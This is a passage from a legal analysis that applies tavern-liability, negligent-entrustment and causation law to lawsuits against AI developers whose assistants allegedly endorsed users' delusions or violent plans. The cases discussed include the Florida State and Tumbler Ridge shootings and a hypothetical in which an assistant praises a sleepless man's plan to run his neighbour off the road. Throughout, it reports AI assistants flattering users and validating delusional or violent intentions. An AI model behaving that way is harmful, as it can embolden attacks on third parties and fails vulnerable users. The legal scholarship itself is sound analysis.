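| *Hawkins v. Conklin* (Oregon, 1988) | Customers threw chairs and threatened people, but the victim did not allege that the tavern knew this when it served them | Claim dismissed |
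| *Long v. Coates* (Washington, 1989) | The customer was very drunk and may have shown a knife | Bar not liable |
| *Waldron v. Hammond* (Washington, 1967) | The attacker had already struck another customer | Tavern liable |
| *Miller v. Staton* (Washington, 1961) | A fight was developing that staff could have stopped | Enough evidence for liability |
| *Christen v. Lee* (Washington, 1989) | Witnesses said that staff saw a confrontation in the lobby | Claim allowed to continue |

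The victims who succeeded were all customers, and they relied on the bar's duty to keep order on its premises. A stranger attacked miles away cannot rely on that duty, but under Washington's rule she can still sue the bar for serving the drinks if the staff had a warning. *Hawkins* suggests that the warning must come before the drink is served. If so, a victim suing over an assistant's replies could not rely on what the developer learned after the last reply.

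Justice Utter dissented in the stabbing case, arguing that a jury should have decided whether the attack was foreseeable. He cited figures showing that alcohol was involved in about 10,000 murders a year, and that between 24 and 72 per cent of attackers in assault cases had been drinking. These figures show how many attackers drink, but a bartender needs to know what share of drunk customers attack someone, which is much smaller. The same mistake would be easy to make about assistants, because so many people use them that plenty of attackers will have done so, even if the assistant had no influence on them.

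Utter had a better argument about the cases that required a warning. Most of them concerned bars that had failed to control a customer, and he thought a bar that had helped create the danger by overserving the customer should be liable on less warning. That reasoning would help someone whose attacker an AI assistant had encouraged. Utter could also cite courts elsewhere that were more willing to hold bars liable. In 1983 a California appeal court left the foreseeability of an assault to the jury, and in 1986 an Ohio court held that a seller who overserves an obviously drunk customer can be liable if the customer attacks someone.

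### Knowledge about users in general and about one user

Before *Chapman* reached the state's highest court, Oregon's Court of Appeals described two ways to prove that a bar should have foreseen violence. A victim can show that the bar had learned from serving alcohol that drunk customers become violent, or that it knew or should have known that this customer was prone to violence.

Mayfield's victims could not show from general experience that the harm was foreseeable, partly because jurors would have had to assume that bar staff knew the medical literature. A victim suing a developer would not face that difficulty. Large developers employ researchers who study how models respond to angry or deluded users, and they can search their own records of real conversations. However, a developer may know how often its model endorses violent plans without knowing how often users carry them out.

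How much that gap matters depends on which act the victim says was careless. Suppose that in one year 500,000 users describe a plan to hurt someone, the assistant calls each plan justified, and one user in a thousand carries it out. The developer should then expect its design to lead to 500 attacks that year. But the chance of an attack after any single reply is only 0.1 per cent. A claim about the design will therefore usually be easier to prove than a claim about one reply, even though the law does not require harm to be more likely than not.

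Knowledge about a particular user matters more when the complaint is that the company kept serving him or failed to warn anyone. OpenAI's software allegedly labeled the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account "gun violence activity and planning". The label is evidence of general knowledge, because a company that creates it acknowledges that some of its users will plan gun violence. It is also evidence of knowledge about a particular person when staff review an account with that label and close it.

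A developer might also say that it could not predict what its own model would do. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that the autonomy of modern AI systems obscures the foreseeability on which liability depends. In their example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the system creates other programs that copy protected material on a scale nobody ordered. They propose that courts use a system's "predictive processing" as a stand-in for foresight, to trace its behaviour back to human choices. This problem is real but smaller in cases about endorsement, where the user is less predictable than the model. Developers know that models tend to agree with users, and they test for it. Under *Cabral*, they need not have predicted the exact words.

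### Earlier incidents, internal documents and lawsuits

Earlier incidents can show what a defendant should have expected. In *Fazzolari v. Portland School District* (1987), a man raped a 15-year-old girl on the grounds of her school. The Oregon Supreme Court held that a jury could find the attack foreseeable because the district knew that another sexual assault had occurred there 15 days earlier. Utter pointed out in his dissent that Florida courts have held that a bar's history of disorder can make an assault foreseeable even if the staff knew nothing about the attacker.

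A company's own documents can also be evidence that a harm was foreseeable. In *Cabral*, a Ralphs manager testified that he had told drivers not to stop beside freeways except in emergencies, partly because other motorists might leave the road and hit them. The justices relied on safety guidelines, including state guidance recommending 30 feet of clear space beside freeways, as evidence that such crashes were foreseeable. They also cited the company's rule as evidence that avoiding these stops was not a heavy burden. Plaintiffs could use OpenAI's 2025 account of its withdrawn update in a similar way.

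Using published risk assessments as evidence may discourage companies from writing them, which is part of Ramakrishnan's worry about tort liability. A court can reduce this effect by treating an assessment as proof that the company foresaw the danger, but not that it responded carelessly.

Earlier lawsuits are weaker evidence because they contain only allegations, but a company that receives several similar complaints has reason to investigate even if some are untrue. The complaints also need to concern harm to other people, since Judge Seeborg's distinction in *Lyons* suggests that suits over suicide may not be enough.

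This evidence counts only if it existed when the assistant replied. The Florida State shooting was on 17 April 2025, a week before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so the company's account of that update is little evidence of what it had foreseen by then. The account would help Adams's estate more, because OpenAI had published it before she died. By the time of the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026, the estate had also sued.

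In June 2026 Florida accused OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. A developer whose assistant encourages an attack in December 2026 will struggle to convince a court that nobody expected violence. It also cannot rely on what it knew when it first released the model, because it can change or withdraw a model that people are still using, unlike a distiller, which cannot change a bottle it has already sold.

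### OpenAI's argument about the Florida State shooting

OpenAI argues in *Joshi* that it could not have known what the gunman planned. The Decoder reports that the company has also said ChatGPT gave him only publicly available information. Reason magazine defends OpenAI on similar grounds, describing neutral answers to questions that were "not obviously asked with murderous intent". If the full conversations confirm this, OpenAI's position is much like that of the Eagles lodge, which served a polite man without knowing that he was armed.

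Tiru Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, has said that OpenAI knew this would happen because "it's happened before" (Fortune, 2026). Earlier attacks by ChatGPT users would be useful evidence, but most of the incidents now before the courts happened after Chabba was killed in April 2025.

She has a stronger answer in Florida law, under which a defendant can owe a duty without foreseeing the particular injury. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation*, a man was injured when his trenching machine hit a buried power cable. An appeal court suggested that the power company owed him no duty because that specific injury was unforeseeable. The Florida Supreme Court rejected that approach and held that a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". It quoted that passage again in a later medical case.

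The particular injury matters at the next stage. Under the Florida test quoted by Barker (2025) in *The Unsuspecting Defendant and Proximate Cause*, the defendant's conduct must have foreseeably and substantially caused "the specific injury that actually occurred". A jury ordinarily decides this question of fact after hearing the evidence. OpenAI's ignorance of the plan may therefore help it at trial, but it is a poor reason to hold that the company owed no duty. Joshi would still have to show that the way ChatGPT answers such users creates a general risk of violence.

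According to Appellate Strategist, Florida's highest court also found that the defendant in *Dorsey v. Reider* (2014) owed the victim a duty, even though someone else deliberately attacked the victim. The defendant blocked the victim's escape during a quarrel after a night of drinking, and a third man struck the victim from behind with a weapon. The defendant was present and took part in the quarrel, however, so the case offers only modest support for a claim against a company whose assistant answered questions from a distance.

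Joshi can also challenge the claim that the questions looked innocent. According to The Decoder's account of her suit, they concerned a weapon, busy times on campus and news coverage of shootings. Each topic might be harmless alone, but asking about all of them gives more cause for concern. How much more depends on the signs in the conversation and whether the company should have noticed them.

### The neighbour hypothetical with and without a plan

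In the original hypothetical, where the assistant praises the man's plan, the victims should have little difficulty proving foreseeability at any of the three stages. People who describe a violent plan sometimes carry it out, this man had said what he would do, and the neighbour's injuries came from that act. Forcing a car off a road also endangers anyone nearby, including the cyclist, who was not part of the plan.

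The victims could probably satisfy even Washington's rule, because a plan to hurt an identified neighbour is a much clearer warning than a switchblade shown to a friend. The developer might argue that the rule requires a warning from the man's actions and that he had only typed, but that argument is weakened by the importance the Washington justices gave to the absence of threats. The developer would then have to rely on the fact that no employee had read the conversation.

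Now suppose the man complains about the neighbour and mentions his lack of sleep but never describes a plan, then carries out the same attack. In Oregon or Washington the claim would probably fail because he, like the drunk customers in *Moore*, had shown signs of impaired judgment but none of violence.

In California the result would depend on how the judge described the category of conduct. Agreeing with complaints about other people covers millions of harmless conversations, and a judge could easily find that violence is not foreseeable. Violence is easier to foresee in a much narrower category, such as confirming a sleepless man's belief that his neighbour is persecuting him. *Cabral* rules out a description so detailed that it specifies the road and the time of day, but it does not settle which of these two categories a judge should choose.

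The Adams case falls between the two versions. ChatGPT is not known to have endorsed a plan, but it allegedly agreed that Adams had tried to poison her son. A man who believes someone has tried to kill him is more likely to become violent than one who believes someone is watching him.

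## What counts as visible impairment in a conversation

The test in alcohol law is visible impairment, meaning outward signs, available to the server at the time, that a person's judgment or control is badly reduced. A bartender can see these signs in a customer's walk, speech and eyes. An AI assistant receives only what the user types, but it receives all of it, and the developer often keeps a copy. A user's words could be signs of impairment even if he never mentions a plan to harm anyone, although courts developed the rules for signs observed in person.

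### Three standards

Serving an obviously intoxicated customer is illegal in every state except Florida and Nevada, according to Medical Xpress (2024), but the wording of the statutes varies. New York and Michigan use the phrase "visibly intoxicated". In *Romano v. Stanley* (1997), New York's highest court traced the phrase to a 1986 amendment. The governor wrote in a memorandum on the amendment that sellers should have "sufficient notice of a customer's condition" before they lose a licence or pay damages. Michigan's standard jury instructions add that the drunkenness must be apparent to an ordinary observer, as the Michigan Supreme Court noted in *In re Kuenner Estate* (2006). Under that standard, a bartender who serves a visibly drunk customer without looking is in the same position as one who notices and serves the customer anyway.

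Texas and California use "obviously intoxicated". This differs little from "visibly intoxicated", since both refer to what an onlooker could see, though the Texas statute adds other conditions.

The broadest standard is "knew or should have known", which lets a court consider information other than the customer's appearance. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Stewart v. Pettie* (1995), a man drank between five and seven double measures in five hours at a dinner theatre and apparently showed no sign of it. The judges held that his waitress knew or ought to have known that he was becoming intoxicated, because she had served the drinks. The theatre still won, because he was with sober companions. Under Michigan's standard, the victim's claim would probably have failed at the start, because nobody saw the man looking drunk.

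### Proving how a customer looked

The best evidence is a witness who watched the customer order. But bartenders have an obvious reason to say they remember nothing unusual, and the customer's friends have often been drinking too. In one case published by New York Courts, Serpico drank eight to ten beers and one or two shots of liquor in two and a half hours. His companion, the plaintiff, said Serpico was loud and stumbling after three or four beers. The bartenders said they had noticed nothing. The judge treated the contradiction as a question of credibility, which juries ordinarily decide.

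If no such witness exists, the victim may turn to a blood test taken after the crash. A toxicologist estimates the customer's blood alcohol when he left the bar by adding the alcohol his body would have eliminated before the test. In the Superior Court of Pennsylvania's *Fandozzi v. Kelly Hotel, Inc* (1998), a customer's blood contained 0.214 per cent alcohol about six hours after he left the bar. The toxicologist put the figure at 0.30 per cent when he left, which implies that his body had cleared about 0.014 percentage points an hour. Courts mostly accept this calculation, but they disagree about whether a person's blood alcohol can show how drunk he must have looked.

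*Romano* concerned Nancy Stanley, who died in a collision after visiting three bars. Her blood alcohol level was 0.26 per cent. Nobody at the first two bars had seen signs of drunkenness, but a pathologist swore that she must have had glassy eyes and trouble controlling her voice while she was at them. The New York Court of Appeals held that a victim can prove visible intoxication without an eyewitness, but that a high reading alone generally does not prove it, because tolerance for alcohol varies widely. The court gave the pathologist's opinion no weight because he cited no research and his specialty, autopsies, had given him little occasion to judge how living people behave when drunk.

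Michigan's judges went further in *Kuenner*, where the majority held that victims needed actual evidence that the drinker had shown visible signs of intoxication. Blood alcohol readings and drink counts could reinforce that evidence but not replace it. Before then, according to the State Bar of Michigan, the state's Court of Appeals had accepted toxicologists' testimony in its place. The drinker, Curtis Breton, had two beers at the Beach Bar and more beer elsewhere, then crossed the centre line of a highway and killed two young men and himself. His blood alcohol was 0.215 per cent, but all four eyewitnesses said he had not seemed drunk. Justice Kelly dissented, noting that Breton had drunk more than 20 beers that day and was driving at over 100 miles an hour.

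The customer in *Fandozzi*, Anthony Shish, had walked to the bar sober. The bartender remembered serving him two or three drinks, but the toxicologist calculated that he must have had the equivalent of more than fourteen beers. Just after leaving, he fell in the road and could not tell the people who helped him where his camp was. He later died of a head injury. The Pennsylvania judges held that the calculated alcohol level, the number of drinks and the accounts of the witnesses outside were together enough to go to a jury, though the toxicologist's opinion about Shish's appearance would not have been enough by itself.

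Pennsylvania's approach seems the fairest of the three because it does not accept a blood alcohol level as a substitute for evidence of how the person appeared, but the case also does not depend on what bar staff admit they saw.

In a case about an assistant, the closest equivalent to a blood test is a diagnosis made after the attack. Suppose doctors diagnose the man in the neighbour hypothetical with psychosis two days later, and an expert testifies that he must have sounded psychotic in the chat. That opinion proves little under the reasoning in *Romano* and *Kuenner*, and it is rarely needed because the court can read what he wrote.

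### How well people recognise drunkenness

Ordinary observers are worse at recognising intoxication than the legal test implies. *Recognising intoxication in healthcare* (Smith, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 50 years of research on clinicians, who have more training in this than bartenders do. In a 1977 Finnish study, emergency doctors recognised intoxication in only 28 per cent of patients with alcohol readings between 0.06 and 0.10 per cent, and in 54 per cent of those between 0.11 and 0.15, though they did much better above 0.25. In one American trauma study, clinicians judged just over a quarter of sober patients to be intoxicated, and were more likely to do so if the patient was young, male, dishevelled or apparently poor. Experience did not reliably help, and heavy drinkers could seem only mildly drunk at dangerous alcohol levels.

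Police officers have similar trouble. Scientific American describes a study in which officers at checkpoints identified only 20 per cent of drivers with readings over 0.10 per cent. In *Police Decision-Making in the Absence of Evidence-Based Guidelines*, Swedish officers and recruits watched films of a witness and rated how drunk the witness was from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the sober witness 2.17 and the witness at 0.15 per cent, nearly twice the American driving limit, only 4.45.

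Researchers have also sent actors into bars to order a drink while pretending to be very drunk. Because the signs are hard to miss, these experiments mostly measure whether servers refuse a customer they can see is drunk. In the San Francisco Bay Area, only 21 per cent of 300 bars and restaurants refused to serve the actors, according to Medical Xpress. In Minnesota, the actors slurred their words and fumbled, and 97 to 99 per cent of establishments served them, according to Newswise's *Restaurants and bars overserve alcohol despite policy designed to deter them*. In a British city, 84 per cent of attempts to buy a drink at 73 premises succeeded, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Law preventing illegal sales of alcohol to drunken customers 'routinely broken'* (2014).

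These rates can change. According to *Long-term effects of an alcohol prevention program at licensed premises*, servers in Sweden refused 5 per cent of such actors in 1996, 46.6 per cent in 1999 and 76.7 per cent in 2016. Their ability to recognise drunkenness is unlikely to have improved fifteenfold, so most servers in 1996 could probably see the signs and served the drink anyway. At the music festivals studied in *Compliance to the Alcohol Law*, servers refused 38 of 52 orders, and in 37 of those refusals they told the actor that he seemed too drunk.

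These results help both sides in a suit against a developer. They support limiting liability to plain signs, because even trained people misjudge subtle ones. They also undermine the excuse that nobody could tell, because a seller with a commercial reason to keep a customer happy may overlook even plain signs. Developers have a similar reason to let an assistant keep agreeing with a user.

### What text can show

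An assistant that communicates in writing cannot detect slurring or swaying. Spelling correction may hide clumsy typing, and the user can reread and correct a message before sending it. But people tell assistants things that few customers tell a bartender. The table lists the most useful signs.

| Sign | What the user may write | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Intoxication | That he has been drinking or taking drugs | How much, and whether it is true |
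| Sleeplessness | That he has been awake for days | The cause, which could be mania or a new baby |
| Delusion | That someone is putting thoughts into his head | Nothing much for a claim like that, but a good deal for one that could be true |
| Incoherence | Broken sentences and abrupt changes of subject | Whether he is ill, dictating, or writing in a second language |
| Age | His birthday or school year | Whether it is true, and who else uses the account |
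| Declared intent | Whom he means to hurt | Whether it is a plan, a story or an outburst |

Two of these signs, declared intent and age, are not evidence of impairment. Declared intent shows danger, but an unimpaired person can declare it too. Age matters because alcohol law treats minors separately, and a bar that knowingly serves a 16-year-old cannot defend itself by showing that he was sober. If courts borrowed that rule, a user's statement that he is 16 would count against the developer even if everything else he wrote was calm. Judge Corley has already described the Tumbler Ridge shooter as someone who identified herself as a minor.

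OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a user who writes that aircraft are targeting him, stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. Any reader would see that something was wrong. The man in the neighbour hypothetical is harder to judge because neighbours do sometimes spy on people, so his remark about four days without sleep is the best evidence of impairment in the chat. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* lists a reduced need for sleep as a symptom of mania, and nobody thinks well after four days awake, whatever the cause.

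The same OpenAI document contains evidence that models can respond to such signs. The company tested two versions of its GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. By its own automated scoring, the earlier version behaved as OpenAI wanted in 27 per cent of them and the updated one in 92 per cent. Both versions received the same kinds of message, and the improvement came from training the model to act on signs already in the text. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the earlier version's failure rate in ordinary use was much lower.

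A product that remembers earlier conversations may also have the user's history to draw on. In *Menow*, the Canadian case about the man ejected from a hotel bar, two of the judges relied on the tavern's special knowledge that he drank to excess and became reckless, according to Canadian Underwriter. But in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the hosts knew that their guest had driven drunk before, and this did not make the crash foreseeable to them. Likewise, an assistant's stored note about a manic episode last year should make this week's sleeplessness stronger evidence of impairment, but the note should not be enough by itself.

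A complete transcript is far better evidence than a bartender's memory, but it invites hindsight bias. Jurors would read three weeks of messages in an afternoon, already knowing that the user went on to harm someone. Remarks that looked like ordinary grumbling on the day may look to them like warnings. A judge could reduce this effect by asking what an ordinary reader would have noticed each time the assistant replied.

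### Impairment that the assistant helped to produce

American law usually makes a bar liable only for the drinks it serves a customer after he looks drunk. The earlier drinks are lawful sales, even when they are what made him drunk. By analogy, a developer would not be liable for an assistant's first sympathetic reply to a user about his neighbour, but might be liable for a similar reply after the user had described four sleepless nights and said he was convinced he was being watched.

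In *Stewart*, the waitress needed no visible signs because she had the drink count. Responsible service courses teach staff to keep one, as Woodall, Buller and colleagues (2024) describe in *Professional Development to Improve Responsible Beverage Service Training*. A developer could count agreeing replies just as easily, but no expert can convert 200 of them into a degree of delusion the way a toxicologist can convert fourteen beers and a man's weight into an approximate blood alcohol level.

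An assistant that has gone along with a user's delusion may also be less able to detect it, because its earlier agreement influences its later replies. Separate software or a person new to the conversation would be a better check, just as a manager starting a shift may notice that a customer is drunk when the bartender who has been talking with him for hours has not.

### Whose perception counts

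Courts generally attribute to a business what its employees learn at work, so they treat a bar as knowing what its bartender saw. In most conversations with an assistant, no employee is present. The model processes the user's words and generates a reply, and a classifier (software that sorts text into categories) may score the conversation for danger. Occasionally a human reviewer reads the conversation.

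The reviewer is the nearest equivalent of the bartender, which is why Lior calls the Tumbler Ridge case "relatively straightforward." OpenAI has said that the shooter's conversations did not meet its threshold for telling the police, which was an immediate risk of severe physical harm. But a reviewer applying that threshold could correctly decide not to report the conversations and still have seen plenty of signs that the user was unwell. If so, the company had notice of the user's impairment, even though by its own standard it had no notice of an imminent attack.

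When no person has read the conversation, the developer can argue that nobody perceived any signs of impairment, because a model is neither an employee nor a legal person whose knowledge belongs to the company. That may not matter under Michigan's ordinary-observer test, which would require the victim to show only that the signs were visible. But the test assumes that an observer was present, as a bartender must be to pour the drink. Applying it literally to an assistant would mean treating the developer as if it had read every conversation users had with its product.

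A "should have known" standard handles this better because a court can ask whether a reasonable developer would have trained the assistant to respond to a statement such as "I haven't slept for four days". The court would not have to decide whether software can know things. The assistant's replies would be useful evidence. If it answered that four days without sleep can distort a person's thinking, and then called the user's plan brave, the developer could hardly argue that the system had been unable to process the warning.

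### A flag that nobody read

The hardest case is the neighbour hypothetical, in which the software flags the chat twice and nobody reviews it. The flags gave the developer more information than an unread transcript would, but less than a reviewer's opinion would.

A developer would argue that a flag is only an estimate of probability and is usually wrong, and that treating every flag as knowledge penalises companies for running the flagging software. New York's legislature wanted sellers to have notice of a customer's condition, and an alert in a queue of 100,000 arguably gives very little notice.

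The victims' best answer comes from the Canadian case *Stewart*. Justice Major wrote that a bar cannot escape liability by deliberately arranging its premises so that nobody can tell when to intervene, because its ignorance would be "the direct result of the way the serving environment was structured" (quoted by Alexi, a legal research company). The remark was not necessary to the decision, since the theatre won. It also concerns intentional arrangements, and a company whose reviewers have fallen behind is different from one that employs none so that it will never learn anything. But a developer decides how many reviewers to hire, and if it hires far too few for years, the difference becomes small.

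A flag, like a blood alcohol reading, suggests a condition without showing how the person came across. *Romano* and *Kuenner* imply that a victim should not be able to win on such a measurement alone. Unlike a blood test, a flag exists while the assistant is still replying, and an employee can immediately open the conversation behind it. The court should read that conversation. If an ordinary reader would have seen nothing alarming in it, the flag adds nothing to the victim's case, but if the signs were plain, the flag should prevent the developer from claiming that it had no reason to look.

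In the hypothetical, anyone reading the conversation would have seen that the man was sleepless, had a fixed suspicion, and planned to force a car off the road. The developer would then have to argue that no one could have reviewed the conversation in time. A bartender sees a customer stagger immediately, but a reviewer may not see a conversation flagged at two in the morning until after the attack. An hour's delay in reviewing the flag is weak evidence of carelessness, while a two-week delay is strong evidence.

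### A calm user with a plan

Suppose instead that the man sleeps well, writes clearly and has no false beliefs. He wants to hurt his neighbour and asks the assistant for help. He is more dangerous than most drunk people but shows no impairment, so the part of dram shop law that depends on visible intoxication would not cover his case.

Negligent entrustment, the first claim in Doe's complaint, fits him better. Section 390 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers a person who supplies a chattel (a movable thing) to someone he knows or has reason to know is likely to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm. The section lists youth and inexperience as possible reasons for that likelihood but allows others, and a declared intention to injure someone is a stronger reason than either.

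A New York suit concerning a snowmobile driver who had died combined a negligent entrustment claim against the couple who owned the snowmobile with a dram shop claim against the hotel where the driver's group had stopped to drink (New York Courts, 2021). The first claim depends on what the owners knew about him when they let him take the snowmobile, and the second on his condition when the hotel served him. A developer could face both kinds of claim over the same user, because it supplies the assistant and also conducts the conversation.

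Entrustment has its own problems. An account with an online service is not obviously a chattel, so plaintiffs would face a dispute similar to the one over whether ChatGPT is a product. The *Restatement* section also uses "reason to know", which is narrower than "should know". A person has reason to know something if he already has information from which a reasonable person would infer it, and he has no duty to investigate further. A developer that never scanned its conversations could rely on that distinction. A developer with an unread flag would find that harder, because it already has the flag and the conversation it points to.

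### Predicting violence and recognising a present state

The false-alarm problem depends on what a developer is trying to detect. In the earlier illustration, the software flagged 90 of the 100 future attackers and about 100,000 harmless people. Suppose reviewers read every flagged conversation and kept 80 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones. That would leave 72 future attackers and about 1,000 harmless people. The process would miss the other 28 attackers, ten whom the software never flagged and 18 whom the reviewers dismissed.

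About one in 15 of the remaining users would be dangerous, which is far too few to justify treating them all as criminals but a much higher risk than most people would tolerate in other settings. The chance that a drunk driver will crash on any one journey home is far below one in 15, and courts still call it careless to serve him.

Reading roughly 100,000 flagged conversations would also be possible. At ten minutes each, they would take about 17,000 hours a year, the work of eight or nine full-time employees. Real conversations can take much longer, and real software may flag many more.

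Requiring two flags on the same user would probably not solve the problem, because the software's errors would seldom be independent. Text that wrongly triggered one flag, such as a novelist's draft about a murder, would probably trigger another. If the errors were independent, the users flagged twice would include 81 attackers and only about 100 harmless users.

The law expects bartenders to recognise that a customer is drunk now, but not to predict whether he will crash. Similarly, an assistant would have to recognise that a user's thinking is disordered now, which is far more common than future violence. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and 0.01 per cent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that this came to about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

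The next table applies the same invented error rates to both tasks, again for 100 million users. The violence column covers a year, and the other column covers a week.

| | Will commit serious violence | Shows signs of psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 100 | 70,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 63,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | About 100,000 | About 100,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.09 per cent | 39 per cent |
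| Left after review, correct and wrong | 72 and 1,000 | 50,400 and 1,000 |
| Share right after review | 7 per cent | 98 per cent |

The software and the reviewers are equally accurate in both columns. Only the size of the group differs, but that makes a flag nearly worthless in the first column and fairly informative in the second. The second column is probably too favourable, because signs of mania are vaguer than signs of an attack and reviewers would disagree about them. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether a model's replies to distressed users were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

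The 0.07 per cent figure is uncertain. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, and that it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would wrongly flag more people than there are in the group it is meant to detect, so a small error in measuring that rate could greatly inflate or shrink the estimate. The figure is also more than a year old, and it covers possible signs rather than diagnoses.

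Recognising the condition would also produce too many flags for people to read. In the example there are about 163,000 a week, which would take nearly 700 full-time reviewers at ten minutes each. But an assistant can change its own reply without waiting for a reviewer, and a mistake then does little harm, since a well user who gets a cautious answer is only annoyed. A mistaken call to the police could harm the user far more. Most people with psychosis or mania never attack anyone, so signs of either give a developer good reason to make its assistant stop agreeing with a user's suspicions, but they are hardly ever enough by themselves to justify reporting the user.

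## Whether the endorsement caused the harm

The developer in the neighbour hypothetical could admit that any reader of the conversation would have seen how ill and dangerous the man was, and still argue that he would have forced the car off the road whatever the assistant had told him. This argument disputes cause in fact. It is more plausible when the warning signs were plainer, because a sleepless man with a fixed suspicion and a finished plan may not need anyone's approval. Sellers of alcohol have made the same argument about customers who arrived drunk.

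### From the sale to the crash

In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim of a drunk driver must show that the drink the bar should have refused contributed to the driver's intoxication, and that the intoxication contributed to the crash. Some statutes relax these requirements. For adult customers, Texas's dram shop chapter expressly requires only that the customer's intoxication was a proximate cause of the damage, not that the seller's alcohol contributed to the intoxication. For drinkers under 18, it requires that the alcohol an adult provided "contributed to" the intoxication.

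Texas judges apply this wording closely. In the Texas Supreme Court's *Borneman v. Steak & Ale of Texas, Inc* (2000), an underage customer drank at least four mixed drinks and four beers at a restaurant and later crashed a car carrying Lea Borneman. The trial judge asked jurors whether the restaurant's conduct had caused the crash, and Borneman argued that the staff should have called a cab. The Supreme Court held that the judge should have asked only whether the driver's intoxication caused the crash, so jurors could not consider the staff's failure to call a cab.

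A later case arose under a statute that does not mention the effect of the sale itself. According to a 2006 opinion that the Texas Supreme Court later withdrew, Roberto Ruiz drank a case and a half of beer while cutting firewood, then bought twelve more cans at a convenience store. About a mile and a half down the road, he hit the Duenez family's car head-on. Jurors awarded the family $35 million, although witnesses disagreed about whether he had drunk any of the new beer.

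In its final opinion in *F.F.P. Operating Partners, L.P. v. Duenez* (2007), a majority of the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that a seller is liable for its own conduct rather than its customer's, so jurors had to divide responsibility between the store and Ruiz, the customer. Chief Justice Jefferson, dissenting, objected that jurors could not assign the store a share without asking whether its sale had contributed to the crash, which the legislature had chosen not to require. The store had conceded that victims need not prove the harm would have been avoided without the sale. Jefferson warned that sellers would now have "a perverse incentive" to prove that a customer was already too drunk for another beer to matter.

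His objection is hard to answer as policy, because one more drink often makes the least difference to the customers a bar most clearly ought to refuse. But the objection depended on the wording of the Texas statute. Jefferson listed four other states, Arkansas, Georgia, Michigan and Tennessee, whose statutes required the sale itself to be a necessary cause, and Tennessee required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. No legislature has relaxed the causal requirement for claims about an assistant's endorsement, so a developer can use the argument that worried Jefferson.

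### The matching links for an assistant

A victim suing over an endorsement has to show that it influenced the user's thinking and that this influence led to her injury. The table compares the steps in this causal chain with those in a drunk-driving case.

| Step | Bar | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The customer drank what the bar sold him | The user read the endorsement |
| Effect on the person | The alcohol made him drunker | The endorsement strengthened his belief or resolve |
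| Act | Being drunker made him drive worse | The stronger belief or resolve led him to attack |
| Injury | The crash hurt the victim | The attack hurt the victim |

In most assistant cases, exposure and injury should be easy to prove, but proving that the exposure caused the injury is harder. Alcohol affects everyone's driving, and a toxicologist can estimate how much a customer had absorbed, but a sentence such as "that's brave" may change one user's mind and have no effect on another's. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support the claim that endorsement strengthens belief, but nobody has measured the effect of stronger belief on violence. Ayanian expects the negligence claims against OpenAI to be decided on causation and to depend heavily on the facts of each case, which seems right.

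### How a higher risk can fail to prove causation

Suppose 1,000 users in the man's position had an assistant that endorsed their plan, and 1,000 similar users had one that challenged it. If 30 people in the first group and 20 in the second carried out the plan, endorsement raised the risk by half. But about 20 of the 30 attacks in the endorsed group would have happened even if the assistant had challenged the plan, so the chance that endorsement caused any particular attack is only about one in three. If each victim had to prove that the endorsement more likely than not caused the attack, all 30 would lose, even though endorsements caused about ten of the attacks.

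The relative risk, RR, is the risk after endorsement divided by the risk after a challenge. The share of attacks due to endorsement is then

(RR − 1) / RR.

In the example, the relative risk is 1.5, so the share is 0.5/1.5, or one third. The share exceeds one half only if endorsement more than doubles the risk.

| Relative risk | Share of attacks due to the endorsement |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9 per cent |
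| 1.5 | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 50 per cent |
| 3 | 67 per cent |
| 10 | 90 per cent |

Drunk driving seldom raises this problem, because intoxication increases the risk of a crash so much. If a very drunk driver is ten times as likely to crash as a sober one, drink causes nine in ten of such drivers' crashes. The problem does arise when the question is whether one extra can caused the crash of a man like Ruiz. If the can raised his risk by a tenth, there was a 9 per cent chance that it caused the crash.

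The result also depends on how a careful developer's assistant would have replied. If the law required only that the assistant not praise the plan, the right comparison would be with a neutral reply rather than a challenge. If 2.5 in 100 users attack after a neutral reply, the share of attacks due to endorsement falls from a third to a sixth. A victim therefore has a stronger case on causation if she can persuade the court that the assistant should have challenged the user, but that duty is more demanding and harder to establish.

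One third is also a minimum, because the formula assumes that endorsement never calms anyone. If endorsement calmed 15 of the 20 people who would attack after a challenge but provoked 25 others, 30 people would still attack, and endorsement would account for 25 of the 30 attacks. A developer that defends endorsement by saying it calms many angry users may therefore be helping the other users' victims prove causation.

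All these figures are invented, and no study comes close to measuring the real ones. Until one does, neither the developer nor the victim can use group data to prove whether the relative risk is above or below 2. The victim has the burden of proof, so she needs other evidence.

### Substantial factor and more than one cause

California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, a term defined in the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation*. Plaintiff Magazine's *What an expert needs to know to testify on causation* explains that a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial and need not be the only cause, but that the test still includes the ordinary requirement that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The test is therefore mostly no easier to satisfy than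 that requirement. If the man would have attacked anyway, the endorsement was not a substantial factor.

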